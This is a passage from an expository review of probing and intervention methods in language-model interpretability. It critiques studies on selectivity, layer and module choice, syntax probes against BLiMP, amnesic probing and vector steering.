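For inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages, so the probes did much better than they could have by memorising words.

For lexemes, selectivity was close to zero at every depth. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the control task is almost the same as the real one. The English data have only 1.5 word forms per lexeme, so a lexeme is nearly an arbitrary label for a word form. If a probe can recognise "walked" at some layer, it can learn both its lexeme and its control label; otherwise it can learn neither. Selectivity would therefore be close to zero even if every layer encoded word identity perfectly.

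Word identity becomes harder for a linear probe to extract in deeper layers, but how much of it remains there in another form is uncertain. The paper concludes that deeper layers encode word identity in an increasingly nonlinear form, and the nonlinear probe did identify lexemes slightly more accurately than the linear probe at most depths. However, its advantage was larger on random labels, which gave it lower selectivity, so some of its advantage on lexemes may come from better memorisation.

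Selectivity depends on the dataset too, because a probe can memorise only the words in its training data. Suppose a share s of the test words also occur in training, and there are k equally common labels. The best score a probe can expect on the control task is then

s + (1 − s) / k

With eight labels, the ceiling on control-task accuracy is about 91% if 90% of test words are familiar, and 65% if 60% are. If accuracy on the real task is 95% in both cases, selectivity will be at least 4 points in the first case and at least 30 in the second, even though the model is the same.

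### The context in which a word appears

Before probing a word, researchers have to decide what text to put it in. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested how much this choice matters. They probed ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for 58 features of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Most of the feature values came from people's ratings or their performance in experiments.

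They obtained each word's vectors by giving the model the word alone, by putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and by averaging its vectors over 50 sentences from web text. The word alone gave the least readable vectors, with later peaks and larger differences between layers. With either kind of context, the curves were much flatter, and selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. Changing the method affected the results about as much as changing the model.

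The choice of measure also changed which layer scored best. Tikhomirova and Wulff scored their probes by R², the share of variation in a feature that the probe predicts. For the control task, they shuffled the values among the words. A probe trained on shuffled values fits noise, so on new words it does worse than guessing the average, and its R² is negative. In this study it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity subtracts this negative number, so it rises most in layers where the probe fits noise most easily. In BERT and similar models, the last fifth of the layers had the highest R² in about 30% of cases but the highest selectivity in only 7%.

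Even so, the features appeared in largely the same order across models. Frequency and other facts about a word's use came in earlier layers, while concreteness and emotional tone came in later ones. To compare the orders, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated an average layer for each feature, weighting each layer by how far selectivity there exceeded its lowest value. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation was above 0.30 between any two models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type.

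This order has an advantage over the rankings of edge-probing tasks because Tikhomirova and Wulff chose 9,966 words that had values for as many of the features as possible, so the examples differ little between features. The exact positions are less certain because the curves are flat. For example, if selectivity over four layers is 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, subtracting the lowest value leaves two small differences that determine the average.

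### Which part of a layer

A layer number also does not specify which of the layer's vectors a probe reads. A transformer layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. Most probes read this stream at the end of the layer.

A middle layer can seem to have lost most information about a word's identity or to have kept it, depending on where it is probed. When Li and Subramani probed only the output of the attention step, lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was about 20–40%, compared with 60–90% in the residual stream. Inflection was readable from both, though somewhat better from the residual stream.

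Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested the choice systematically, with more than 144,000 evaluations of linear probes on language and vision models. They read the vectors at eight points within each layer. For every combination of layer l and point m, they measured the gain over the usual choice of the final layer's residual stream:

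gain(l, m) = accuracy(l, m) − accuracy(final layer, residual stream)

Choosing both the layer and the point within it gave substantially larger gains than choosing only the best layer of the residual stream. In language models, one fixed location did well across tasks. It was just after the second normalisation step, which rescales the vectors before the feedforward network, in the layer 60% of the way up. On average, it gave 86% of the gain from the best combination of layer and point. Odonnat and colleagues found that combination by comparing test scores, which overstates its gain because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

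One of their vision experiments shows that changing only the test examples can change which layer probes best. The team trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with added blur, snow or noise. As these distortions became more severe, the best layer was lower in the network.

### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

All these experiments measure what a probe can read. If models also use that information, we might expect those with more readable syntax to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests for this relationship in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

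They trained three syntax probes on newspaper text. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which recovers a syntax tree from distances between vectors. The second was a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, and the third predicted each word's parent in the tree. To make the probes rely less on word meaning, they subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vectors at higher layers. They then used the layer with the best score on newspaper text, which for most models was in the first half of the network.

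To test behaviour, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in a small way that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "the girl hurt herself" and "the girl hurt himself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

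The slope β₁ is the difference in BLiMP accuracy that goes with a one-point difference in probe score.

| Probe | Slope, all of BLiMP | p-value | Slope, subject-verb agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | −0.108 | 1.0 |
| Rotated structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | −0.119 | 1.0 |
| Parent word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.205 | 1.0 |

None of these slopes is statistically significant. Subject-verb agreement is the more surprising failure, since choosing the right verb form seems to require knowing which noun is the subject. (The p-values for agreement are corrected for testing 13 grammatical phenomena.)

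The only significant relationship was between the first two probes' scores and accuracy on agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because of a control probe, which they trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning. Its scores correlated strongly with accuracy on a BLiMP test of irregular word forms, which has little to do with word meaning. The general quality of a model's vectors could confound the comparison by raising both probe scores and accuracy on grammar tests.

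With only 32 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The structural probe's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with a probe score ten points higher would be three points more accurate on BLiMP, which would be an important difference. The models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could hide a link between how well a probe can read syntax from a model and how well the model handles grammar.

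The comparisons within each model avoid that problem, and they are also negative. If a model relied on the tree that the probe recovers, it should make more mistakes on sentences where the tree is wrong. But in more than 85% of the BLiMP sets, the tree scores for pairs the model got right largely overlapped with the scores for pairs it got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the most relevant link in difficult sentences, such as the one from subject to verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40–60% of cases. If the probe finds the link in half of the sentences, the two results will match half the time by chance, however accurate the model is.

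These results are a good reason not to substitute a probe score for a grammar test. They don't establish that the models don't use syntax, since a model could use it at a layer other than the one where the probe scores highest.

### Removing or adding information

A more direct test is to run a sentence through the model up to some layer, alter the vectors there, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the output with the original output. If removing a property makes the model worse at choosing a verb, for instance, the model was using some of the removed information.

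Elazar and colleagues took this approach in 2021 with amnesic probing, the experiments in which erasing a highly readable property did not reliably do much damage. The simplest way to erase a property from a vector h is to find the direction w that a linear probe uses, scaled to length 1, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

That probe can then no longer distinguish the labels. Another probe may still detect the property along a different direction, so the researcher may have to repeat the step several times. Each repetition removes more of the vector, including any other information encoded along those directions.

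Models sometimes use the information a probe finds. Lasri and colleagues (2022), cited by Li and Subramani, found that BERT relies on linear representations of grammatical number (singular or plural) when it makes verbs agree with their subjects. BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs, so erasing only the direction found with nouns could leave the number of the verbs intact.

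Researchers can also add information, a method called steering. Li and Subramani averaged the vectors of words with one inflection and subtracted the average for another. To turn "jumped" into "jumping", they added a multiple λ of this difference to the word's vector:

h′ = h + λ × (average of "-ing" forms − average of "-ed" forms)

Steering at moderate strength (λ = 5) usually changed the inflection that the probe predicted. In models where a few directions dominate the middle layers, steering worked less well in those layers, although probe accuracy stayed high.

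Li and Subramani measured the probe's prediction, not the model's output, so their results don't show whether the model uses inflection, as they acknowledge. The result is also almost inevitable for an accurate linear probe. With λ = 1, the average "-ed" vector moves exactly to the average "-ing" vector. With λ = 5, it moves five times as far, so a linear probe that can distinguish the two averages will nearly always change its answer. To test whether the model uses inflection, the experiment would have to check whether the words the model predicts next fit "jumping" better than "jumped".

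### Steering the model's own answer

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured the output of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. On four families of simple tasks, Xun compared what a probe could read from each model's vectors with what the model's own answers revealed. Xun scored both using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5.

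The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers improved much more slowly, rising in the largest model from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end of training. Information was therefore readable long before the model could express it in its answers. However, a nearly perfect score after less than 1% of training suggests the probe may have picked up something simple in the wording of the prompts.

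Xun then added the probe's direction to the vectors and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose relative to its closest rival. To allow for the disturbance that any edit causes, Xun repeated this with random directions of the same length:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the answer made it less likely. Steering helped significantly only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. A smaller replication with two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

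According to the paper's subtitle, representations "become readable before they become causal", where "before" means earlier in training. Xun edits only one location in each model, so the results don't establish an order of layers. The order in time is also doubtful, because steering along these directions never became reliable. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases suitable for analysing the order, but defines suitable cases as those whose milestones occur in the expected sequence. The data do support the claim that a property can be easy to read throughout training without its probe direction being a useful way to control the answer.

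Xun's explanation is that later computation depends less and less on the part of the vector that the probe reads. But steering can also fail when the model does use the property. Suppose a vector has two numbers, x = p + n and y = n, where p is the property and n is unrelated noise. The best probe calculates x − y, which cancels the noise and gives p exactly. Suppose also that the model's answer is x + y, which equals p + 2n. Changing the property by 1 then changes the answer by 1. But steering along the probe's direction adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y, so the answer stays the same.

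The size of the edit could matter too. In the largest model, the usual size of the component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so an edit of length 1 went from about 26 times the usual size to less than half of it. The oversized early edits may explain some of the cases where steering backfired. Xun tried several strengths and found no effect at any of them in the 43 null cases, so weak edits are less likely to explain those. But measurement noise was highest in the two largest models, where it exceeded the study's largest effect, so small effects could have gone unnoticed there.

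### The examples behind an intervention

Intervening on a model doesn't remove the problem of the dataset. The effect of an edit is an average over test sentences, and different sentences may depend on different layers. Imagine that erasing a noun's number reduces a model's accuracy on verb agreement by these amounts:

| | Erased at layer 3 | Erased at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject next to the verb | 20 points | 5 points |
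| Subject far from the verb | 5 points | 20 points |
| Overall, 90% of subjects next to the verb | 18.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Overall, 90% of subjects far from the verb | 6.5 points | 18.5 points |

Number seems to matter at layer 3 with the first mix and at layer 8 with the second. Both results reflect real causal effects in the same model. Context length can reverse a ranking of tasks through the same arithmetic, except that the measure there is a probe's score and here it is a loss of accuracy.

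The examples in a dataset also determine what an intervention changes. If most of the past-tense verbs are "said", the average difference between the representations of past and present verbs will contain information about speech as well as tense. Erasing or adding that direction would then affect both, and the result could be different on sentences with other verbs.

Neither Li and Subramani nor Xun tested whether a different mix of examples would change which layer responds most to an edit. To test this, one would edit each layer in turn, using directions estimated from a balanced set of words, and report the effect on the output separately for short and long examples.
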